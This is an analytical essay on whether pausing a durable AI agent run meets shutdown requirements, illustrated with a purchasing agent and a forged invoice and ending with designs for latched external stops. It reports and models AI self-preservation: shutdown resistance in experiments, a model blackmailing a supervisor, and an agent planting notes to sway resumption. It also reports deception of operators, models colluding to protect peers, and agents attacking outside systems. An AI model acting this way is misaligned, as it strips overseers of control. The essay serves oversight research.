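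The guarantee doesn't carry over directly to a durable runtime, because a runtime pause holds the agent still instead of overriding its action. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that the proposed solution overrides the agent's action. In one of the paper's small test environments, an interruption holds the agent in place, and an agent that seeks the highest reward presses a button that disables the interruption.

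The theorems also concern agents that learn from their interruptions, but the purchasing agent's model does not learn during a run. The theorems would matter if a company trained its next model on records of past runs. The company could not safely avoid the problem by leaving out the runs that operators stopped, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is also likely to introduce a bias.

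Orseau and Armstrong's formula doesn't set how long an interruption lasts. A follow-up on groups of agents, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), sets I to 1 when the button is pushed and to 0 when it is released. Orseau and Armstrong left open the case that most resembles planned maintenance, a scheduled interruption such as "every night at 2am for one hour". They wanted the agent to prepare its current tasks so that the stop does little damage, and thought this might need a completely different solution.

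### Shutdown as the last step

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. The paper studies a button that causes the agent "to stop operating". In its model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts once more. The model ends there, so nobody can resume the agent.

Soares and colleagues did not define shutdown as permanent. For a simple agent on one computer, they imagined it "suspending itself to disk" before turning off the power, and Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the problem in the same way. In a durable runtime that would be a pause, because the run could continue from the saved state. They also considered an agent that has begun to construct a building. Stopping its machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but taking down what it has built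 first would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. They concluded that defining shutdown is a hard problem in its own right.

Their first two theorems show that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the button press if it values a pressed button too little, and to cause the press if it values it too much. They then added a correction that makes a pressed and an unpressed button equally valuable to the agent. This removes the simple motive to manipulate the programmers but creates other problems. The agent won't give up even a little value to make the programs it creates obey the button. It can also gain by pressing the button when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5, but building an arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, because the correction rewards the agent as if only heads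 were possible.

None of these results requires the stop to be permanent. They compare the value of being stopped with the value of continuing, and the possibility of resuming changes only the value of being stopped.

In Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, the stop is explicitly final. Thornley writes a run as a list of what the agent achieves at each step, so ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that it achieves 6, then 2, and then shuts down. Nothing can come after "shutdown". Three theorems follow, each under stated conditions on the agent's preferences:

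- An agent that prefers its prospects without a press will reliably try to prevent one. The proof compares only the two prospects, so it should also cover a pause that the agent would rather avoid.
- An agent that can tell better results from worse ones will usually have such a preference. If it compares short and long runs in which it discovers between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 pairs, and it can lack a preference in at most 6.
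- A patient agent will give something up early to prevent a press later. If it would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, it will forgo the 50 to avoid a shutdown at step 2.

The third result holds only if the shutdown is permanent. If the agent could discover its 50 facts, wait through a pause and then discover the other 101, it would gain nothing by forgoing the 50.

*Human Control* (2023) also uses a single on-or-off shutdown instruction, and it counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too. By that test, if Temporal pauses the purchasing agent but its child workflow keeps ordering goods, the agent has not shut down. The paper justifies studying a single instruction by arguing that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down, but for a paused run that holds only until someone resumes it.

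### What a stop costs the agent

Consider an agent that earns 1 unit per step for 10 steps and values nothing else. Someone stops it after step 3.

| Type of stop | Total earned | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 3 | 7 |
| Two-step pause, with a deadline at step 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Two-step pause, no deadline | 10, finishing at step 12 | 0 |
| Stop, then resumption with probability p, no deadline | 3 + 7p on average | 7(1 − p) |

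The last row includes termination (p = 0) and a pause that is certain to end (p = 1). The agent expects to lose 3.5 units at p = 0.5 and 0.7 units at p = 0.9. A deadline increases the expected loss. If the delay is two steps and the work must end by step 10, resumption recovers only five units, so the expected loss at p = 0.9 is 7 − 0.9 × 5 = 2.5.

An impatient agent loses something from a pause even without a deadline. If each step of delay reduces a unit's value by 10%, the seven remaining units are worth about 5.2 when the stop arrives. The agent loses all of that if it is terminated and about 1 if it is paused for two steps.

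The loss is also the most that the agent would pay to avoid a certain stop. If the stop is uncertain, it would pay less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the operator presses the button, and the agent can reduce it to zero by deceiving the operator at a cost of χ units. In the theorem of Soares and colleagues, the agent deceives the operator if the value of being stopped is below

(10 − χ) − (0.5 / 0.5) × χ = 10 − 2χ

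A terminated agent ends with 3 units, so it benefits from deception whenever deceiving uses up less than 3.5 units. If the agent is sure to be resumed, it ends with 10 units, so it never benefits from deception.

This arithmetic may exaggerate the danger. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's preferences, and that continuing to run could conflict with some of them. An agent with such goals might accept even the seven-unit loss.

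A deadline also creates a difficulty for one proposed solution. Thornley suggests exploring agents that have no preference between some outcomes, which might include a short run and a long one. An agent with no preference between those two would have no reason to avoid termination. But Thornley also argues that a useful agent must usually prefer better results to worse ones in runs of the same length. With a deadline at step 10, a run with a two-step pause is as long as an uninterrupted run but produces 8 units instead of 10. The agent could therefore accept termination and still resist the pause, unless its designers counted only active steps toward a run's length.

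### A motive to influence whoever can resume

If a stop is final, the agent can gain only by preventing it, but if someone can resume the run, the agent can also gain by making resumption more likely. In the table, each 0.1 increase in p gives the agent another 0.7 units.

Suppose that the agent would lose 1 unit of value by disabling the stop. It would disable a termination, because that would save 7 units. It would not disable a stop if p, the probability of being resumed, were 0.9, because only 0.7 units would be at stake. But suppose it can write a persuasive note into its saved state, which uses up 0.1 units and raises p to 0.95. The agent would write the note, because the increase in p is worth 0.35 units. The same note would be worthless under a final termination.

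A paused agent cannot act, so it would have to influence people before the pause or through something that is still running. The purchasing agent could describe its payment as urgent in a note that the operator will read before deciding. It wouldn't need to lie, and the operator would have trouble telling the note from an ordinary status report.

In tests, models have pressured the person who controls a shutdown. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

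Help could also come from another model. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model had to evaluate another model or manage its weight files, and doing the job faithfully would have led to the other model's shutdown. All the models tested took steps to protect the other model at significant rates, though nobody had told them to. These scenarios involved shutdowns, not pauses, but a maintenance agent with permission to unpause runs would be in a similar position.

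An agent can also have an incentive to seek a pause, and to discourage anyone from ending it, when it expects its remaining steps to go badly. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

### When someone can undo the off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave the agent a reason to want a stop to work. Their robot aims at whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks that paying an invoice is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, because the invoice may be forged. Acting at once is worth

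0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a human who knows that the invoice is forged will stop the payment. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. The gain comes from the human's knowledge, since waiting would never be better than the better of the other two choices if the human decided at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly finds that a robot has less reason to allow a stop if it is very certain of what the human wants and knows the human is irrational.

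The game ends once the human has decided, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left longer sequences to future work. A durable runtime adds another move, because a stopped robot can be resumed. Suppose a recovery script that has no record of the forgery resumes the robot with probability p, and the robot then pays. Waiting is now worth 6 − 4p, so the robot's gain from leaving the switch alone falls to 4(1 − p). A high p means that an agent that only collects units loses less by being stopped, but it weakens this robot's reason to defer, because resuming it without a check cancels the human's veto. If someone checks the invoice before resuming the robot, the veto keeps its value.

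Later work still treats shutdown as a single decision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) attaches a yes-or-no shutdown instruction to each act, so it cannot represent "stop now and decide later".

### Shutdown-resistance experiments

Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported in 2025 that some models avoided a shutdown to finish their work. According to Thorstad, Palisade asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, and they had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

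OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

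Palisade's basic test did not tell models whether the stop was final. Thorstad notes that they had no reason to think it would do more than interrupt their task. Palisade found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again, but Thorstad gives no rates for that condition.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points in the other direction. It attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to a misguided attempt to complete the task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt gave shutdown priority. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared in three leading models when the team explained that it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. But that explanation told the models both that the stop was final and why it was happening, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. Palisade's researchers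 agree that a drive to finish the task explains much of the behaviour. If they are right, a credible promise that the task will continue should reduce resistance.

The largest recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), did not include such a promise. It inserted a stop request into records of agents at work and asked seven models to respond. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check that the request came from its real operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% in recorded conversations with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% everywhere. When Fable 5 had no way to check a request, it ignored 23% of the Terminal-Bench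 requests.

Two of the six requests bear on whether the finality of a shutdown affects resistance. One told the model that the requesting team had cancelled the task, and it produced the least resistance in all three settings. This fits the idea that models resist in order to finish their work, since a cancelled task no longer needs finishing. The other told the model that an incident was "preempting" its task, which sounds more like a pause. It produced more resistance than average on Terminal-Bench 2 (6.1%) and in the developer conversations (2.4%). But models that resisted it usually doubted that the request was genuine, so the result is weak evidence about pauses.

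On SWE-bench Verified, resistance also rose from 0.3% for requests near the start to 1.2% for those near the end, as more models claimed to be nearly finished. An agent rewarded only for a completed repair would behave this way. If it earns 10 units at the end of a ten-step task and nothing before, a termination after step 9 makes it lose all 10 with only one step left. An agent that earns 1 unit per step would lose only 1 at that point, so it should resist less as it nears the end. On Terminal-Bench 2, resistance peaked in the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end.

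*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) does not separate a pause from a shutdown either. It measured whether text on web pages could halt harmful agents, and scored when an agent stopped, not whether it could continue. Biyani and colleagues define a stop as a reply from the model, which they say "does not establish a lasting process shutdown". A direct comparison would give models the same task and request, and vary only what they learn about resumption.

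These experiments also can't show how often agents resist in real use. Perez notes that no real-world rates exist, that the dilemmas are stylized and that models often suspect a test. Perez adds that a model's resistance has no effect until the program around it carries out the model's output. While Temporal's service holds a run, it gives the workers no new steps for that run, so the model has no turn in which to object to the pause.

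## When does a pause meet a shutdown requirement?

A pause meets a shutdown requirement if nothing can continue the run until a responsible person has checked it and approved continuing. Neither LangGraph's nor Temporal's stop commands guarantee this by default. Terminating a run doesn't guarantee it either, because someone can start the same work again. An operator can get much closer by combining a pause with controls outside the runtime, such as withdrawing the agent's access to the payment service.

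### Six tests for a stop

No law or standard specifies what a stop must do to a saved run. The tests below are one interpretation of the legal texts, machine-safety rules and experiments on resuming agents, taken together. Someone with different priorities could add or drop a test.

1. **New steps:** the run starts no new step while the stop is in force.
2. **Work under way:** steps that had already started come to an end, or someone can establish what they did.
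3. **Persistence:** the stop survives restarts, retries and schedules.
4. **Release:** only a named party can lift the stop.
5. **Recheck:** someone checks the approvals and the facts again before the run continues.
6. **Record:** the record of what the agent did survives the stop.

The reason for the stop determines how many of these matter. An operator who holds payments for an hour while the bank's system is down mainly needs the agents to start nothing new and to stay stopped until the bank recovers. An employer who suspends a recruitment system because it may be harming applicants needs all six, for every run and every schedule.

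### Scoring seven kinds of stop

The table applies the tests to the purchasing agent when an operator stops it during step 4, while it is paying the supplier. The table assumes that the developer has added no controls, that LangGraph runs in Python's "sync" mode and that Temporal's payment activity sends no heartbeats.

| Stop | New steps | Work under way | Persistence | Release | Recheck | Record |
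|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph cancel, "interrupt" | Yes: the worker stops executing the run | No: the bank may have paid without LangGraph recording it | Partly: the server should not retry the run, but cron jobs and queued runs still start | No: any caller with access to the thread can resume it | No: the checkpoint keeps the old approval | Yes: the server deletes nothing |
| LangGraph cancel, "rollback" | Yes: the worker stops executing the run | No: the bank may have paid, and no trace of the attempt remains | Partly: no run is left to retry, but cron jobs and queued runs still start | No: anyone who can answer the reopened question can restart the payment | Partly: the manager has to approve again, but nobody has to ask the bank | No: the server deletes the run and its checkpoints |
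| LangGraph drain | Partly: no new super-step starts, but the payment can still retry | Yes: LangGraph waits for the payment step and saves its result | No: LangChain expects the next process to resume the run | No: any caller with access to the thread can resume it | No: the run continues from its saved state | Yes: the checkpoints survive |
| Temporal pause | Partly: none in this run, but child workflows continue | Partly: Temporal can record the result but doesn't signal when the work has ended | Partly: the pause outlasts worker restarts, but a schedule may start another run | No: anyone who can start a run can unpause this one | No: the run uses the old approval | Yes: the history includes the result, the requester's name and the reason |
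| Temporal cancel | Partly: the workflow code can run clean-up steps or ignore the request | No: the run can close while the payment is still going through | Partly: the closed run stays closed, but a schedule may start another | No: anyone who can start a run can begin the work again | Partly: a new run asks the manager again, but a reset may reuse the approval | Partly: the history expires and may lack the payment's result |
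| Temporal terminate | Yes: the run closes and, by default, so do its child workflows | No: the payment can continue, and its result can't enter the history | Partly: the closed run stays closed, but a schedule may start another | No: anyone who can start a run can begin the work again | Partly: a new run asks the manager again, but a reset may reuse the approval | Partly: the history expires and lacks the payment's result |
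| Kill the process | No: another Temporal worker continues, though a LangGraph library run waits for a new call | No: the bank may have paid without the runtime recording it | No: recovery software treats the kill as a crash | No: any worker or caller can continue the run | No: the run continues from its saved state | Partly: the saved state survives, but not the fact that someone ordered a stop |

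Every stop fails on release because, by default, anyone who can start a run can also restart a stopped one. None fully passes on persistence. Adding up the marks would be misleading because a single failure can be enough to let a payment go out. For example, a drain passes on work under way and on the record, but it is the worst LangGraph command for a suspected forgery because it lets the payment finish.

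Experiments show that cancelling a run may not stop work already under way. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) cancelled runs in the LangGraph library (1.2.7) and in Temporal (server 1.31.2) while a tool was busy on a separate thread. In both, the caller saw that the run had been cancelled, but the tool's effect still happened afterwards. When the same Temporal activity sent heartbeats, it received the cancellation request in time and the effect did not happen.

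*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a similar fault in its authors' own program. When they pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion in all three attempts. The paper recommends different messages for a step that did not run and a step that did not finish. For the purchasing agent, only a step that did not finish would require a call to the bank.

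An approval pause inside a LangGraph graph also lets through independent actions due in the same super-step, as the forum test with nodes c1 and c2 showed. Khan confirmed this on 1,000 random graphs, each with one approval question. All 577 such actions ran while the question was still open. None of the 331 independent actions due in later super-steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions after the question on its own branch. A developer should therefore never place a payment in the same super-step as its approval question.

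### The case for a pause

A pause preserves evidence better than termination does. When the operator pauses the purchasing agent during step 4, Temporal can still record whether the payment succeeded. Temporal also keeps the history longer, because the retention period starts only when the run closes. In Temporal Cloud, the company pays for the paused run's history as active storage.

An abrupt stop can also cause damage. Perez compares AI agents with chemical plants, where a running process keeps heat and pressure under control and a sudden halt can cause the release operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order. Similarly, when a US court halts a dangerous workplace operation, the law lets staff stay to stop it "in a safe and orderly manner".

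Terminating a payment agent can leave a transaction half done. If an operator terminates the purchasing agent after it pays the supplier (step 4) but before it emails the confirmation (step 5), the supplier may send the invoice again. If the operator pauses the agent instead, it can still send the email when it resumes. The case for pausing is stronger for an agent that moves money between several accounts, and weaker for one that only reads documents.

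The last advantage of a pause is that it preserves the run's work. People hesitate to use a stop that destroys a day's work. In 340 of the 972 cases in Perez's incident data where nothing stopped the system, a stop was available but nobody used it. Perez did not measure why, so the figure doesn't prove that fear of losing work was the reason.

A calculation with invented costs shows when a cheap pause is worth its risks. Suppose a pause costs 20 euros in staff time, and terminating the run for a genuine invoice costs 200 euros because people have to repeat the work. Let q be the probability that the invoice is forged, and r the probability that someone resumes the paused run before anyone has checked it. Paying a forged invoice loses 4,000 euros. The expected costs are

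- **Pause:** 20 + 4,000 × q × r
- **Termination:** 200 × (1 − q)

| Probability of forgery (q) | Cost of termination | A pause is cheaper if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 euros | 40% |
| 50% | 100 euros | 4% |
| 90% | 20 euros | Never cheaper |

A pause therefore suits an early suspicion, and termination suits near-certainty. The operator can also pause the run first and terminate it if the evidence of a problem gets stronger.

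### The case for termination

The main argument against a pause is the r in that calculation. A paused run can be resumed at any time, so the pause has to hold every hour until someone terminates the run. One careless command, script or maintenance agent is enough to resume it. After termination, the run itself can no longer be resumed.

Saved state can also preserve the problem that prompted the stop. Suppose a coding agent reads a web page containing malicious instructions, and an operator pauses it when it starts to behave oddly. The instructions are still in the saved conversation, so resuming the agent sends them to the model again.

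Some designers treat a freeze as incomplete because a frozen agent can resume. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes OpenShell, Nvidia software that runs agents in sandboxes (isolated environments). Deleting a sandbox cuts it off from its supervisor program, so a frozen agent inside cannot resume.

The agent report by Bengio and colleagues defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, so a pause counts as one form of control. But the report also recommends that developers offer graduated measures, from slowing an agent down to pausing it, isolating it and finally terminating it. One of its examples, IBM's "containment ladder", ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. On this reading, a system that can only pause does not meet the principle.

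### Can a new run undo a termination?

Those who think a pause is enough can reply that termination isn't final either. Anyone with the invoice, the agent's code and permission to start runs can start a new run with the same instructions. In Temporal Cloud, the same people can start and unpause runs, so termination doesn't reduce the number who can undo the stop.

The reply is right about who can restart the work, but a new run doesn't start with the old run's saved results. A resumed purchasing agent already has the model's verdict and the manager's approval, so it goes straight to the payment. A new run has to read the invoice again, ask the model again and wait for the manager, so there is another chance to catch the forgery. These checks may still miss it, since a manager who approved the forgery once may approve it again.

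The calculation can include this. Let s be the probability that someone starts the work again after a termination and the new run pays the forged invoice. Termination then costs

200 × (1 − q) + 4,000 × q × s

If s equals r, the pause is cheaper whenever the probability of forgery is below 90%. If the repeated checks stop half of these payments, s is half of r, and at q = 50% the pause is cheaper only when r is below 8%. The previous limit was 4%, so the reply weakens the case for termination but does not refute it.

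The difference between pausing and terminating a run grows with the amount of saved state. When terminated, the purchasing agent loses one verdict and one approval, while an agent that has worked for three weeks loses its plans, its notes and everything it has learned about the people it deals with. That loss is intended if the operators stopped the agent because of its plans, but wasteful if they stopped it because a server was failing.

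A new run can also repeat a payment the old one already made, so neither kind of stop protects the 4,000 euros unless something also controls the payment.

### A latched stop outside the agent

A stop that controls the payment no longer depends on whether the run is paused or closed. It would have five parts.

The company keeps a list of held invoices that the agent can't change, and the payment service reads it before every payment. Bengio and colleagues likewise call for stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, and cite Singaporean guidance that a kill switch should run on a separate control system. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* points out that checking once per step adds little overhead but can miss an action, while checking before every action and every new request prevents this.

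Khan's SoundGate is a separate program that must admit each action before it takes effect. It holds actions during a pause, refuses them after a rejection or cancellation, and admits a repeated action only once. Khan tested four language models on tasks chosen to provoke actions before approval. In 215 of 1,200 runs, LangGraph carried out a sensitive action while an approval question was open. This never happened with SoundGate. The gate added about a millisecond to each write. It controls only the actions that go through it.

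*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a shutdown controller for tests of AI agents. The controller uses records of the agent's activity to find related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. People then decide whether testing can safely resume. For a LangGraph run, such a controller could use a drain request, which LangChain intends for outside supervisors as well as shutdown signals.

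The order of these steps can matter because an agent may have set up a task that starts when the agent's regular signal stops. In that case, the controller has to disable the task before stopping the agent, since stopping the agent first would trigger it. If the records are incomplete, the controller may also have to interrupt unrelated work.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, revoking an agent's authority should invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of any sub-agents. This works even if the agent doesn't cooperate. But an operator also has to block new credentials. OpenShell issues fresh ones whenever a sandbox restarts, so a restart could give a stopped agent access again.

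Revocation can't call back work that another service has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, set out a procedure for this:

1. Each grant of authority has a number, which rises when someone withdraws the grant, for example from 7 to 8. After that, nobody can issue new credentials under number 7.
2. Each service that acts for the agent puts up a fence, which refuses later requests under number 7.
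3. Each service reports what it had accepted before its fence went up.
4. A checker matches the messages that services sent with those that others received, so that it doesn't miss a request in transit.
5. The checker returns one of three verdicts: nothing can still act on the old authority, something can, or the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as success.

Zhu and Wang tested whether an action the agent had scheduled before the stop would still go through. It did in both runs where the operator only cancelled the task, and in one run that withdrew the authority without a fence. In both runs with a fence, the receiving service refused the action. The service also refused after a restart, and when an out-of-date process tried to act. The tests did not involve a real outside provider. If a bank offered neither a fence nor a reliable way to look up requests, the verdict would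 remain "insufficient evidence".

Withdrawing authority can also stop work that should continue. If the same ordering agent serves both the purchasing department and the warehouse, shutting it down would cancel the warehouse's valid orders. In Zhu and Wang's procedure, a shared task may continue if it has independent authority and the system records the switch to that authority.

An operator can keep the evidence without leaving the run resumable by saving a read-only copy of its state. On the Agent Server, the operator can cancel with "interrupt", copy the run record and checkpoints to separate storage, and then delete the thread. On Temporal, the operator can pause the run, wait for the payment to end, copy the history, and then terminate the run.

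The copy needs protection too, since someone with write access to the checkpoint database could load it back. It should contain no working credentials, and the people who run the agents should not be able to alter it. Bengio and colleagues list preserving audit evidence, revoking credentials and ending sub-agents among the tasks of retiring an agent, but leave the method to future work.

The hold list has its own permissions, so it can provide the separate right to resume that Temporal Cloud lacks. Anyone could unpause the purchasing agent, but the payment would fail until a named person had removed the invoice from the list and given a reason. Removing the invoice only permits the payment. Someone still has to restart the run, just as resetting an emergency stop doesn't restart the machine.

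Many more people can be allowed to place a hold than to lift one, because a mistaken hold only causes a delay. Placing a hold still requires an identity check. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's.

With a latched stop, a payment service that cannot read the hold list must either refuse every payment or let every payment through. Engineers often design process plants to fail safe, so that a loss of power or signal shuts the process down. A company that likewise chooses to refuse payments will sometimes be unable to pay anyone because a database has failed.

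The list would also attract attackers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. According to Perez, they found it only because it had accidentally stopped the plant.

### Kill switches and incidents

Companies already sell parts of this design. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but this is the seller's description, not a test result.

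Okta, which sells login and identity software, uses "kill switch" for a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its access tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire or someone revokes them. If the purchasing agent received a one-hour token at 15:55 and an administrator completes the procedure at 16:00 without revoking it, the agent can still pay until 16:55.

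An incident in July 2026 showed that the target of an agent's attack can stop it without access to the agent's run. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested found a way to communicate with one another, and 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Blocking an agent at its target protects only that target, so it can't replace stopping the agent's run.

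Ordinary stop commands also fail outside experiments. Khan collected 13 public reports of stops and approval pauses that did not work as users expected. One user reported that part of a LangGraph agent kept running after a cancellation. Another reported that a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after it had timed out or been cancelled. The reports don't show how often such failures happen.

### Stopping the purchasing agent step by step

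Suppose the purchasing agent runs on Temporal and began paying the supplier at 15:59. At 16:00 an operator suspects that the invoice is forged. The company's own payment service sends requests to the bank, which may take up to ten minutes to process each one. The bank's list of payments lags by up to three minutes. Each run has its own payment token.

| Time | Action | Test it serves |
|---|---|---|
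| 16:00 | The operator puts the invoice on the hold list, with a name and a reason. The payment service refuses any further request to pay it. | New steps, persistence |
| 16:01 | The operator pauses the nightly schedule, the child workflow that orders goods and then the run itself. | New steps, persistence |
| 16:02 | A security colleague revokes the run's payment token and blocks new ones. | Persistence, release |
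| 16:13 | The operator asks the bank whether the payment went through. | Work under way |
| 16:20 | The operator copies the event history and the bank's answer to the evidence store, then terminates the run and its child workflow. | Record |
| Next day | The finance director, the only person who can lift the hold, decides whether the invoice is genuine. | Release, recheck |

The payment service sent nothing for this invoice after 16:00, so an empty answer from the bank is reliable from 16:13. Without the hold list, the service could have retried at 16:05, and the operator would have had to wait longer.

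If the invoice is forged, it stays on the list permanently. The list blocks the payment even if the supplier's system submits the invoice again or someone resets the old run. If the bank has already paid, the company has to ask for the money back.

If the invoice is genuine and still unpaid, the finance director removes it from the list and records why. A colleague unpauses the schedule, restores the run's right to a token and starts a new run. The manager receives a new request showing the invoice's version and amount, and the payment service checks both against the approval before paying. If the bank has already paid the invoice, nobody starts a new run, and a colleague sends the supplier the missing confirmation.

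Terminating this run loses little work. If it contained weeks of work, the operator could leave it paused after 16:20. Even if someone then unpaused it by mistake, the agent would have no token, and the payment service would still reject the invoice.
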